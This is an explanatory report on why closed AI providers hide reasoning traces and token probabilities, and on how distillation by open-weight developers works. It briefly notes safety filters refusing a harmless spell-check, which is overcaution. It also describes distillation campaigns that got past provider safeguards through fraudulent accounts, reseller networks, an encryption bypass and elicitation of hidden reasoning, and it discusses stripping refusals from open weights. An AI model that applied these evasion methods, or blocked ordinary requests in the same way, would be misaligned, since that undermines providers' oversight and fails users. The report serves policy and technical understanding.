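# Withheld reasoning and answers at closed AI providers, and the effect on open-weight models

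## What closed providers withhold and how models learn from each other's outputs

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer adjusts during training. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the companies keep the weights private and sell access through apps and an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive outputs. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Several of the best-known open-weight developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

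Closed providers and open-weight developers compete for customers, and open-weight developers can also learn from closed models. A company can buy answers from a closed model and train its own model on them. This is distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. Closed providers' terms of use forbid competitors from doing this, and since 2024 the providers have also reduced what their models reveal. People who follow the field disagree about how much this slows open-weight developers. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what a provider withholds and how a student learns from the rest.

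### Four things a provider can withhold

Token probabilities are the least visible of the things closed providers withhold. Before each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. An API customer normally receives the drawn token but not the full set of probabilities.

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working on a task, before its final answer. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how this works in gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. The model emits a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its working in ordinary text, then emits another marker and writes the answer. A small program reads the markers and sends the working to a separate stream. A provider that hides the trace either does not forward that stream or sends a reasoning summary instead, a shortened account that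 usually comes from another model.

Closed models also refuse some requests on dangerous subjects, or leave details out of their answers. The filters that enforce this block harmless requests too. When Ronacher asked one of OpenAI's models to check the spelling of his post about reasoning traces, its safety filters blocked the request, and he switched to Kimi, Moonshot's open-weight model.

A provider can also keep a whole model from general release. Some of these models go only to vetted customers, and others never leave the company. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that leading laboratories keep internal-only models to generate training data for the models they sell. An outside developer cannot distill from a model it cannot query, but it may be able to distill from models trained on its outputs.

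### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015. In their version, the student is trained to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. For example, after "1071 = 2 × 462 +", a teacher might give the correct number, 147, a probability of 0.95, give 157 a probability of 0.03, and spread the remaining 0.02 over the rest of its vocabulary.

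The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course on post-training, sets out the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Take a text of $J$ tokens that follows a prompt, and let $V$ be the vocabulary. Write $q_j(k)$ for the teacher's probability that token $k$ stands at position $j$, given the prompt and the text before that position, and $p_j(k)$ for the student's:

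$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k \in V} q_j(k)\,\log p_j(k)$$

The loss is the negative of a sum over every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary, where each term is the teacher's probability for the token times the logarithm of the student's probability for it. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

An API does not give a customer $q$ in full, so, as Interconnects points out, nobody can do this with a model they reach only through an API. What people now mean by distillation is a cruder procedure:

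1. Collect prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its responses.
3. Throw out the wrong or badly written responses, and perhaps edit others.
4. Pair each prompt with a response that survived.
5. Train the student to reproduce those responses, token by token.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Its loss uses only the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote, $\hat{u}_j$:

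$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p_j(\hat{u}_j)$$

In the example, the student is trained to output "147" but isn't told whether the teacher gave that answer a probability of 95 per cent or 51 per cent. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) uses the usual names for the two signals, calling the full probabilities soft labels and the text alone hard labels.

Both losses train the student to match the teacher's distribution. Lambert shows that the classic loss splits into two parts, $H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. The first is the teacher's own randomness, which is fixed. The second measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and training can reduce only this part. SFT on sampled text aims to reduce the same distance, but with a noisier estimate. If the teacher continued "1071 = 2 × 462 +" a thousand times, it would write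 147 about 950 times, and the average SFT loss would be close to the loss computed from the teacher's full probabilities. A developer without those probabilities can therefore recover some of the information in them by buying more text.

Another weakness of SFT, which more text does less to fix, is that the student trains only on what the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues its own text, so a mistake puts it in a situation its training didn't cover, where another mistake is more likely. Lambert borrows a result from research on training robots and other agents by imitation: a student that errs at a rate $\epsilon$ per step on the teacher's texts can accumulate errors in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$ over a text of $L$ tokens. If the teacher also corrects the student's own attempts, this falls to $\epsilon L$. Lambert treats the result as an analogy for language models, but the concern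 is greater for longer texts, such as reasoning traces.

On-policy distillation provides that correction. The student writes text, and the teacher scores each token. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and both models must split text into tokens in the same way, so developers mostly use it among their own models. Hugging Face finds it in several 2026 open-weight recipes, including those for DeepSeek-V4, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Alibaba's Qwen3 developers report that it gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time. A closed provider that withholds probabilities therefore prevents rivals from using its model as a teacher for this efficient method, though they can still use their own teachers.

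### Where supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sit

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes that knowledge into useful behaviour. SFT commonly comes early in post-training, because examples quickly show a model what form its working and answers should take. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts a task many times, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

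In practice, developers alternate between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek's model card for R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, describes two SFT stages, which give the model its initial abilities, and two RL stages, which are used to find better ways of reasoning and fit the model to human preferences.

Developers can use distilled text directly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Another model's outputs are harder to use in reinforcement learning (RL), because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts takes up most of the compute used in RL, and another model's outputs can't replace them. A closed model can still help with supporting tasks. Lambert lists writing new prompts, labelling which of two responses is better and checking answers among the tasks that developers now give to other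 models.

SFT and RL also depend on each other. RL gives the student a single reward for a whole attempt, while SFT on a teacher's text gives it a training signal at every token. If the student never reaches a right answer, it earns no reward, and RL has nothing to reinforce. Training on good worked examples can improve the student enough that some attempts succeed. For small models, such examples may even work better than RL. DeepSeek reported that small models trained on R1's reasoning did better than small models that learned to reason through RL.

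Text from a teacher model does not reliably improve the student model trained on it. Interconnects describes many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse, for reasons researchers could not predict, and treats choosing and mixing such data as its own research problem.

### One problem, three records

Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, includes an example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. Anthropic publishes the answer and a summary of the reasoning but not the full trace, so the trace below is invented in the style of open-weight models. The summary is Anthropic's, lightly condensed.

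| Record | What the developer stores | What SFT lets the student imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21 | The result, with no working |
| Answer with summary | Use the Euclidean algorithm. 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. 462 = 3 × 147 + 21. 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. So 21. | A clean method, carried out without mistakes |
| Answer with full trace | Factorise? 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. 1071 is less obvious, try Euclid. 2 × 462 = 924, and 1071 − 924 = 157. No, 147. Then 462 − 441 = 21, and 147 = 7 × 21 exactly. So 21. Check: 1071 / 21 = 51, 462 / 21 = 22, and 51 and 22 share no factor. Good. | The method, the choice between methods, the repair of a slip and the final check |

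The SFT loss is summed over the stored tokens, so training can teach only what the record contains. Training on the answer alone pushes the student to produce "21" immediately, and the student may just memorise the question-answer pair. The summary teaches a procedure that also works on other numbers, but it omits the correction of "157" to "147". This omission matters because errors compound, as described above, and a student whose examples contain no mistakes gets no practice in recovering from one.

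An answer without its reasoning trace is more useful in RL than in SFT. A developer who knows that the answer to a problem is 21 can have the student model attempt the problem a hundred times, using its own reasoning, and reward the attempts that end in 21. This works without a trace as long as some attempts succeed. Providers cannot easily prevent this use of their models, because the answer is what customers pay for.

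The summary looks better in this example than it usually would, because the whole solution fits in four lines. Traces for harder problems can be much longer. OpenAI says in its API guide that its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. Examples in public training sets have also become longer. Lambert's figures work out to about 190 tokens per prompt for Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 set of chat examples, and about 8,300 for OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning set. A one-paragraph summary of thousands of tokens has to omit nearly all of the search. It would take experiments to find out whether the student model needs the search, because the records alone can't show this.

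### How providers came to hide reasoning

OpenAI set the pattern for withholding reasoning on 12 September 2024, when it announced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved an average of 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, against 12 per cent for GPT-4o. OpenAI showed users a summary of the reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) justifies this choice on the grounds of user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, such as manipulating the user.

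The monitoring argument is that a reasoning trace is useful to a monitor only if training has not taught the model to make it presentable. An unpolished trace may contain things OpenAI would not want to show customers. The company therefore left the trace as it was and hid it. It conceded that this had disadvantages and said it had tried to offset them by training the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Of the three reasons, only competitive advantage concerns rival developers, and OpenAI did not say how much it mattered to the decision.

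Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, which it claimed performed on a par with o1. It published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, along with six smaller models distilled from R1, and changed its terms to let customers use API outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* translates the press release, in which DeepSeek says that the API also gives users the chain of thought. Anyone who wanted full reasoning traces from a strong model now had a lawful source.

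Anthropic also showed its traces at first, though it kept its weights closed. In February 2025 it let users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) argues that visible reasoning helps people check answers and helps researchers spot deception. The company also warned that the trace might not reflect what drove the model's answer, and that attackers might study it to get around the model's safeguards. In rare cases, where the trace touched on subjects such as dangerous weapons, Anthropic would encrypt that part. It did not list distillation by competitors as a drawback. It called the feature a research preview and left undecided whether later models would show their reasoning.

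Google and Anthropic moved to summaries in May 2025. Google had stopped returning raw reasoning from its Gemini API months earlier, but had left it visible in AI Studio, its workbench for developers. When summaries replaced it there too, developers protested in a thread on Google's forum titled *Massive Regression*. A reply from Google acknowledged that some uses required the raw text and said the company could explore bringing it back. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* identifies the writer as Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind. He defended the summaries on the grounds that very few users of the Gemini app ever read the raw reasoning. Interconnects suspects that fear of distillation was the likelier motive.

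Anthropic began summarising its models' reasoning with Claude 4, on 22 May 2025. It told Axios that summaries would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models" (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). At first, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, a smaller model condensed only the longest traces, about 5 per cent of the total, and customers who needed the raw text could ask the sales team for access.

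### What each provider shows in late 2026

Providers have since tightened the rules. According to Anthropic's current guide, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace, and its newer models return a summary only if the customer asks for one. OpenAI's API also returns summaries only on request, and some customers must first verify their organisation. Google's *Gemini thinking*, from May 2026, describes much the same arrangement.

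| Provider | Standard API response | On request | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer | Summary | Not available |
| Anthropic (newer models) | Answer, with the reasoning field left empty | Summary | Not available |
| Google | Answer | Summary | Not available |

All three charge for the full trace, including the part the customer never sees. Google explains to its customers that the model has to generate all of its reasoning before anything can summarise it.

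Customers do receive the reasoning trace, but it is encrypted. A model in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning to continue, and many customers keep the conversation history on their own machines. The providers therefore send an encrypted copy, which the customer returns with the next request and the provider's server decrypts. OpenAI's API drops this encrypted reasoning if the customer switches to a different model family, a weaker model or another organisation's account, and, from GPT-6.2 onward, if someone has edited the earlier conversation. OpenAI describes these removals as "one of our safeguards against distillation". Anthropic's recent models may also refuse requests meant to elicit the reasoning in the answer, and the API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction".

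Developers of open-weight models can't hide the reasoning from whoever runs the weights, because that person sees every token. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host its open-weight models to return the raw reasoning by default, but says OpenAI's own hosted models will not do so for now.

### Three views of what withholding does

One view is that providers are right to withhold reasoning because full traces are valuable training material, competitors have gone to great lengths to collect closed models' outputs, and hiding the traces protects both a commercial lead and the safeguards built around closed models. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A second view is that open-weight developers would keep up anyway, since they can run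 RL themselves and learn from other open-weight models and from plain answers. A third is that withholding mainly harms people who were never trying to copy anything, such as developers who can no longer see why a model failed and researchers who study how models reason. The second and third views are compatible, and many critics of withholding hold both.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much full reasoning traces help a student model that already has the answers and perhaps a summary. In VentureBeat's report, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University says that competitors can use raw traces for distillation, but he also points to experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct results learned about as well as models trained on carefully chosen ones. If traces do matter, providers still need a way to keep them from a determined competitor without imposing more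 on honest customers than they will accept. The current size of the gap between closed and open-weight models is also disputed, as is how much of it withholding could explain. Refused answers and unreleased models raise a different problem, because they may push customers towards open-weight models while also keeping dangerous help out of reach, and these two effects support opposite policies.

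## The case for withholding reasoning

A frontier model costs its developer a great deal in computers, staff and data, and a rival that buys enough of the model's answers can avoid part of that expense. For this reason, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of large AI developers) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, a Washington think tank) argue for keeping reasoning traces private. They add that rivals already collect closed models' outputs in bulk, that models trained on those outputs lack the safeguards of the originals, that nobody can undo the damage once such a model's weights are public, and that training on closed models' outputs weakens US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

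Withholding reasoning is meant to prevent unauthorized distillation, which means training on a model's outputs in breach of its owner's terms or access rules. Providers usually call this adversarial or illicit distillation, but definitions differ in scope. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, covers any systematic, unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to improve another. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers only the use of US models on behalf of a foreign adversary or of companies under its jurisdiction. A Californian start-up that secretly trained on Claude would break Anthropic's terms but fall outside the CNAS definition. Its free-riding would raise the commercial objection to distillation but not the security objection, which is about China.

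### What a rival gets from the outputs

AI companies spend heavily on protecting their weights from theft, but a competitor can distill a model by training on its outputs, without access to the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation can give a competitor another laboratory's capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

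CNAS distinguishes four uses of a teacher model's outputs. A developer can ask the teacher for synthetic data, meaning invented scenarios and tasks, which has become more valuable as developers run short of fresh text from the internet. It can collect the teacher's reasoning traces and train on them. It can have the teacher clean a training set by finding duplicates, junk and subtle errors. And it can use the teacher to grade a student model's attempts in RL. Some grading is easy, such as checking a sum, but judging whether a student has translated an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking any features takes a very capable model. A developer that lacks one may want to use a rival's.

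These gains can compound, because good examples make RL more productive and a developer can feed what the student learns into the pretraining of the next model.

Of these four uses, only the collection of reasoning traces requires the text that providers hide. A company that hides its traces still sells solutions, invented tasks, cleaned data and grades, so the case for hiding traces is much narrower than the case against unauthorized distillation. Defenders of the practice can reply that traces are valuable and that a provider can withhold them, unlike answers, and still have a product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* lists the collection of reasoning among the most urgent forms of the problem, because a trace shows how a model reaches an answer.

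CNAS concedes that nobody can directly measure how much a student model gains from distillation. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside analysts lack the starting model, its developer's private data and the distilled data, and training runs on this scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of software engineering and science than on abstract puzzles. This may be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but CNAS accepts that they may equally well have spent limited resources on the skills with the most commercial value.

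CNAS therefore infers from the companies' behaviour that distillation helps them. It argues that they are skilled, well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market, and that relying on distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help. CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and measurements by the research group Epoch AI in which distillation improved some public models' scores on particular benchmarks. China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is underdeveloped, which suggests to CNAS that developers get such data elsewhere.

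The companies' behaviour suggests only that they expected the outputs to be worth more than they cost. Buying text from a model costs far less than training a frontier model, so a sensible company would buy it for even a small improvement. CNAS's argument requires a large gain, and only the circumstantial evidence supports that.

### The campaigns that providers have disclosed

The most detailed public account of such collection is the one Anthropic published on 23 February 2026. The three laboratories that Anthropic accused were DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and their 16 million exchanges come to some 670 for each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of the traffic concerned agentic work, in which a model acts over many steps and uses other software as it goes. The three campaigns differed greatly in size and purpose:

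| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning across varied tasks; grading for RL; ways to answer politically sensitive questions within Chinese censorship | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision; in a later phase, Claude's reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
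| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; using and coordinating tools | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 16 million exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't list reasoning traces among the things MiniMax sought. DeepSeek, whose campaign did produce written-out reasoning for training, accounts for about 1 per cent. The total is therefore better evidence of demand for Claude's coding skill than for its hidden reasoning. MiniMax could still have obtained most of what it wanted if Claude had shown summaries in place of traces.

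Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a report carried by Euronext. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the targets were again software engineering and agentic reasoning.

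Other providers have seen campaigns that did target reasoning. Google reported one that used more than 100,000 prompts, but did not say who was behind it. In February, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, as quoted by Computer Weekly. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning.

OpenAI first noticed low-level activity at the start of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation. These numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but the operators in this case were after only the hidden text, and they obtained some of it.

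OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of this activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether everything it had seen was related. It gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that it would share nothing further "for security reasons". OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying that someone trained a model on the text.

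### How far to trust the accusers

All these numbers come from companies that compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic has described its grounds for naming each laboratory but hasn't published the underlying records. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* notes that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's tally of Moonshot's traffic.

Part of that traffic could have an ordinary explanation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so people there who want it go through resellers, which breaks the access rules whatever they use it for. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. An AI company's programmers might also use Claude simply to write software. That would produce a lot of agentic coding traffic, and they too would switch to a better model on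 the day it came out.

Anthropic replies that it can infer the purpose from the pattern of prompts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at one narrow skill, don't look like ordinary use. Anthropic also says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. This is good reason to believe that the campaigns took place, but weaker support for the exact totals, for which Anthropic gives no margin of error.

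US intelligence has also backed the accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said these companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

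Intelligence agencies, and not only commercial rivals, now make the accusation. They can draw on sources that companies lack, but they also serve a government that is competing with China over AI. A count of tokens also can't establish that distillation contributes enough to be the core of a strategy.

### What the accused say

The companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and the White House soon accused the company of distilling American models to build it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot had still not commented a week after the release. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) found researchers who defended Moonshot by pointing to the lack of evidence, and some who credited the model's technical innovations.

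The Chinese government has replied much more fully, denying the charge and arguing that distillation is normal. Its embassy in Washington called the claims about Kimi K3 "entirely unfounded", and in September foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress in AI to technological self-reliance, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports. China's Ministry of Commerce says that many US companies have distilled Chinese models in their own research. Its September statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, describes distillation as a neutral technique and accuses Washington of "double standards".

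Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the ministry's July statement. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both positions can be true, since Chinese companies could be distilling one another's open-weight models, but the second is not evidence for the first.

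The charge of double standards is only partly fair. American providers object to distillation without permission, not to the technique itself, which they routinely use on their own models. The September advisory doesn't call the technique illegitimate either. DeepSeek's terms allow American companies to distil its models, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their competitors the same permission.

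It is awkward for the accusers to appeal to consent, however, because they trained their own models on books, articles and websites, mostly without the writers' consent. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* treats the two companies' complaints of data theft almost as a joke, and Fortune's (2026) article on Anthropic's accusation raises the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. This objection weakens the claim that providers have a moral right to their models' outputs, but it doesn't affect the security argument, which depends on whether copying works and whether copies are dangerous.

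### Whether copies lose the safeguards

A closed model has two kinds of safeguards. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and separate filters check what users send and what the model returns. The filters stay on the provider's servers, so a distiller never gets them. Few refusals end up in the distiller's training data, because a distiller who wants coding skill asks coding questions, which the teacher model rarely refuses. A student model trained on 100,000 solved programming problems gets better at programming, including the kind an attacker needs, but learns almost nothing about when to refuse.

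The Frontier Model Forum reaches the same conclusion. It expects distilled models to keep strong coding abilities but "little, if any" of the source model's safety training, though it offers no measurements. It worries similarly about scientific reasoning, which may help with chemical or biological weapons.

A developer can give a distilled model its own safety training, so the model's safeguards depend on what the developer chooses to add. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was already using Claude to help restrict its models in one way, by having them avoid topics censored in China.

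A further objection is that anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can train its refusals away, whether the developer distilled the model or trained it from scratch. Even if DeepSeek had copied Claude's safety training perfectly, users could still have removed it. Refusals in an open-weight model do stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. But missing safeguards are a problem with capable open-weight models in general. Distillation adds to the problem mainly by making those models more capable, and nobody has measured by how much.

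The argument also works differently for governments than for individuals. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories could feed copied capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS also fears that AI with the hacking ability of the best American models would make Chinese intrusions into US infrastructure faster and harder to detect. A government with its own AI industry gains capability from distillation, but it can have a model built without refusals, so it matters little whether Claude's safeguards survive copying. Lost safeguards matter most for criminals and small groups, who must use whatever models they can find.

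Reasoning traces raise another safety concern, separate from their use in training rival models. OpenAI says that extracting the protected reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. For example, if a model works through a dangerous procedure in its trace but leaves it out of its reply, showing the trace reveals the procedure. This is a good reason to hide such passages, but not to hide the working on a maths problem. Anthropic's selective encryption of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning showed that a provider can hide dangerous passages and leave the rest visible.

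### Open release

A provider that discovers misuse of a closed model can ban the account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model, but these measures don't affect copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Anthropic says that the risk "multiplies" when a developer publishes a distilled model's weights, because the capabilities then spread beyond any single government's control. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities through distillation, others can freely distil from that developer's model. Banning the accounts that the first developer used would not reverse this spread.

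Every open-weight release is permanent, though, whether or not the model was trained on distilled data. The harm that distillation adds depends on how much earlier it makes the release possible. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model with dangerous hacking skills in March. Distillation gave attackers six extra months if the laboratory would otherwise have reached that level in September, but only one if it would have got there by April. Hiding reasoning traces could have prevented only the harm done in that extra time. Critics who think open-weight developers would keep up without distillation are in effect saying that the real figure is closer to one month.

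### Chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China in order to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. Distillation lets them partly avoid this limit. When a Chinese company has Claude write training examples or grade a student model's work, American data centres do the computing, which, as CNAS notes, frees the company's own scarce chips for other uses.

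Anthropic concludes that observers are wrong to take China's progress as proof that chip controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It also concludes that distillation at scale needs advanced chips, and that the controls therefore limit copying as well as independent development.

These conclusions are compatible because collecting data takes much less hardware than using it. A customer needs hardly any hardware to send requests to Claude, but a lot to train a large student model on the responses or to run RL. Distillation can therefore ease a chip shortage but not end it.

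China's Commerce Ministry sees a different motive for the American accusations. A spokesperson said they reflect the pursuit of a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic says it has consistently supported export controls, and CNAS recommends strengthening them. Those positions are a reason to ask for evidence that China's progress depends "in significant part" on distillation, though not to dismiss their argument. Anthropic's count of exchanges doesn't provide that evidence. Blocking distillation would make the chip controls much more effective if it accounts for most of China's recent progress, but if it accounts for little, Chinese developers have advanced mainly by their own efforts despite the controls, and hiding reasoning traces would do little to slow them.

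## The case that open-weight models would keep up anyway

Nathan Lambert thinks distillation explains less of China's progress in AI than Anthropic and CNAS claim. He writes the newsletter Interconnects and helped build Olmo 3, a model whose weights, data and code the Allen Institute for AI has published. The writer behind Interconnected, a separate newsletter, agrees with him, and both visited leading Chinese laboratories in 2026. They think closed models' outputs give an open-weight developer a useful start, but that most of the finished model's strength comes from elsewhere. Lambert expects open-weight models to keep trailing closed ones, and he doubts that distillation has much effect on the size of the gap.

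In February 2026 he wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic was right to be concerned about distillation, but that he wouldn't call it "a crucial factor" in Chinese companies' post-training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that he thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as the physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. The developer can collect problems, buy solutions from a frontier model and use them for a first round of supervised fine-tuning, but then still has to generate and filter much more data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning.

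Lambert agrees with the providers that reasoning traces are valuable. He says developers get this SFT data by coaxing hidden reasoning out of the API, and that the data "would be very hard to train on" otherwise. But he disagrees with them about whether a developer needs traces from the best closed models when open-weight models supply their own, and about how much SFT contributes to the final result.

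The newsletter Interconnected treats distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good training data. It predicts "a temporary setback for some labs" if providers manage to block distillation permanently.

### Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a student model has to learn from its own attempts. A correct solution from Claude can't replace them, because it doesn't show which of the student's habits lead to right answers and which lead to wrong ones.

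Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using about five times as much computing to generate attempts as to update the 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much for the 7-billion-parameter version. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the first phase of DeepSeek-R1's RL alone produced about 2 trillion tokens, several hundred times as much text as DeepSeek used for R1's SFT. Epoch had to guess how many problems each training step covered, and says the true figure could be half as large.

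A closed model could still grade the attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this. Lambert doubts that this matters much. He argues that graders give messy signals and that developers short of money and chips couldn't afford to run the most expensive models at the scale RL requires. Because DeepSeek made few requests, he thinks it was experimenting or preparing its own grader. Olmo 3's developers used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, to grade answers that a simple program couldn't check.

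But Olmo 3's scores complicate the argument. After SFT on other models' reasoning traces, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 per cent on the 2025 AIME. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, raised this to 70.7. RL raised it to 72.5, and a longer run of RL to 78.1. So imitation had already produced most of the final maths score. RL did far more for following precise instructions. The score on one test of this, IFBench, rose from 37 per cent after SFT to 68 at the end. Scores were still improving when the developers stopped the longer run because they had run out of computing resources.

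Lambert says that distillation mattered more before developers scaled up RL, and Olmo 3 is consistent with that. But the argument applies only to companies that can run RL at scale. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build RL tasks, quote a founder who finds trailing laboratories more interested in SFT. He says that large-scale RL is hard to set up, whereas adding data to an SFT mix is easy. Lambert believes the leading Chinese laboratories have excellent RL systems. A weaker open-weight developer would depend more on text from other models, so it would lose more if good traces became scarce.

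### The strongest model is often not the best teacher

Even when a developer wants traces, the best closed model may not be the best source. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build SFT data for reasoning. They would change one part of the method, produce 31,600 examples, train the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and average its scores on eight tests of maths, coding and science. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scores higher on those tests.

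Guha and colleagues then built a set of 1.2 million examples with QwQ as the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this set scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME, while the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 38 per cent. The teacher accounts for only part of that difference, because Guha's group had also improved the questions and collected many answers to each.

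Olmo 3's developers had already trained their model on traces from QwQ-32B and R1. They report that continuing supervised fine-tuning with traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model than theirs on most tests, "outright hurts" performance. They took this as a sign that their model had learned nearly all it could from imitation.

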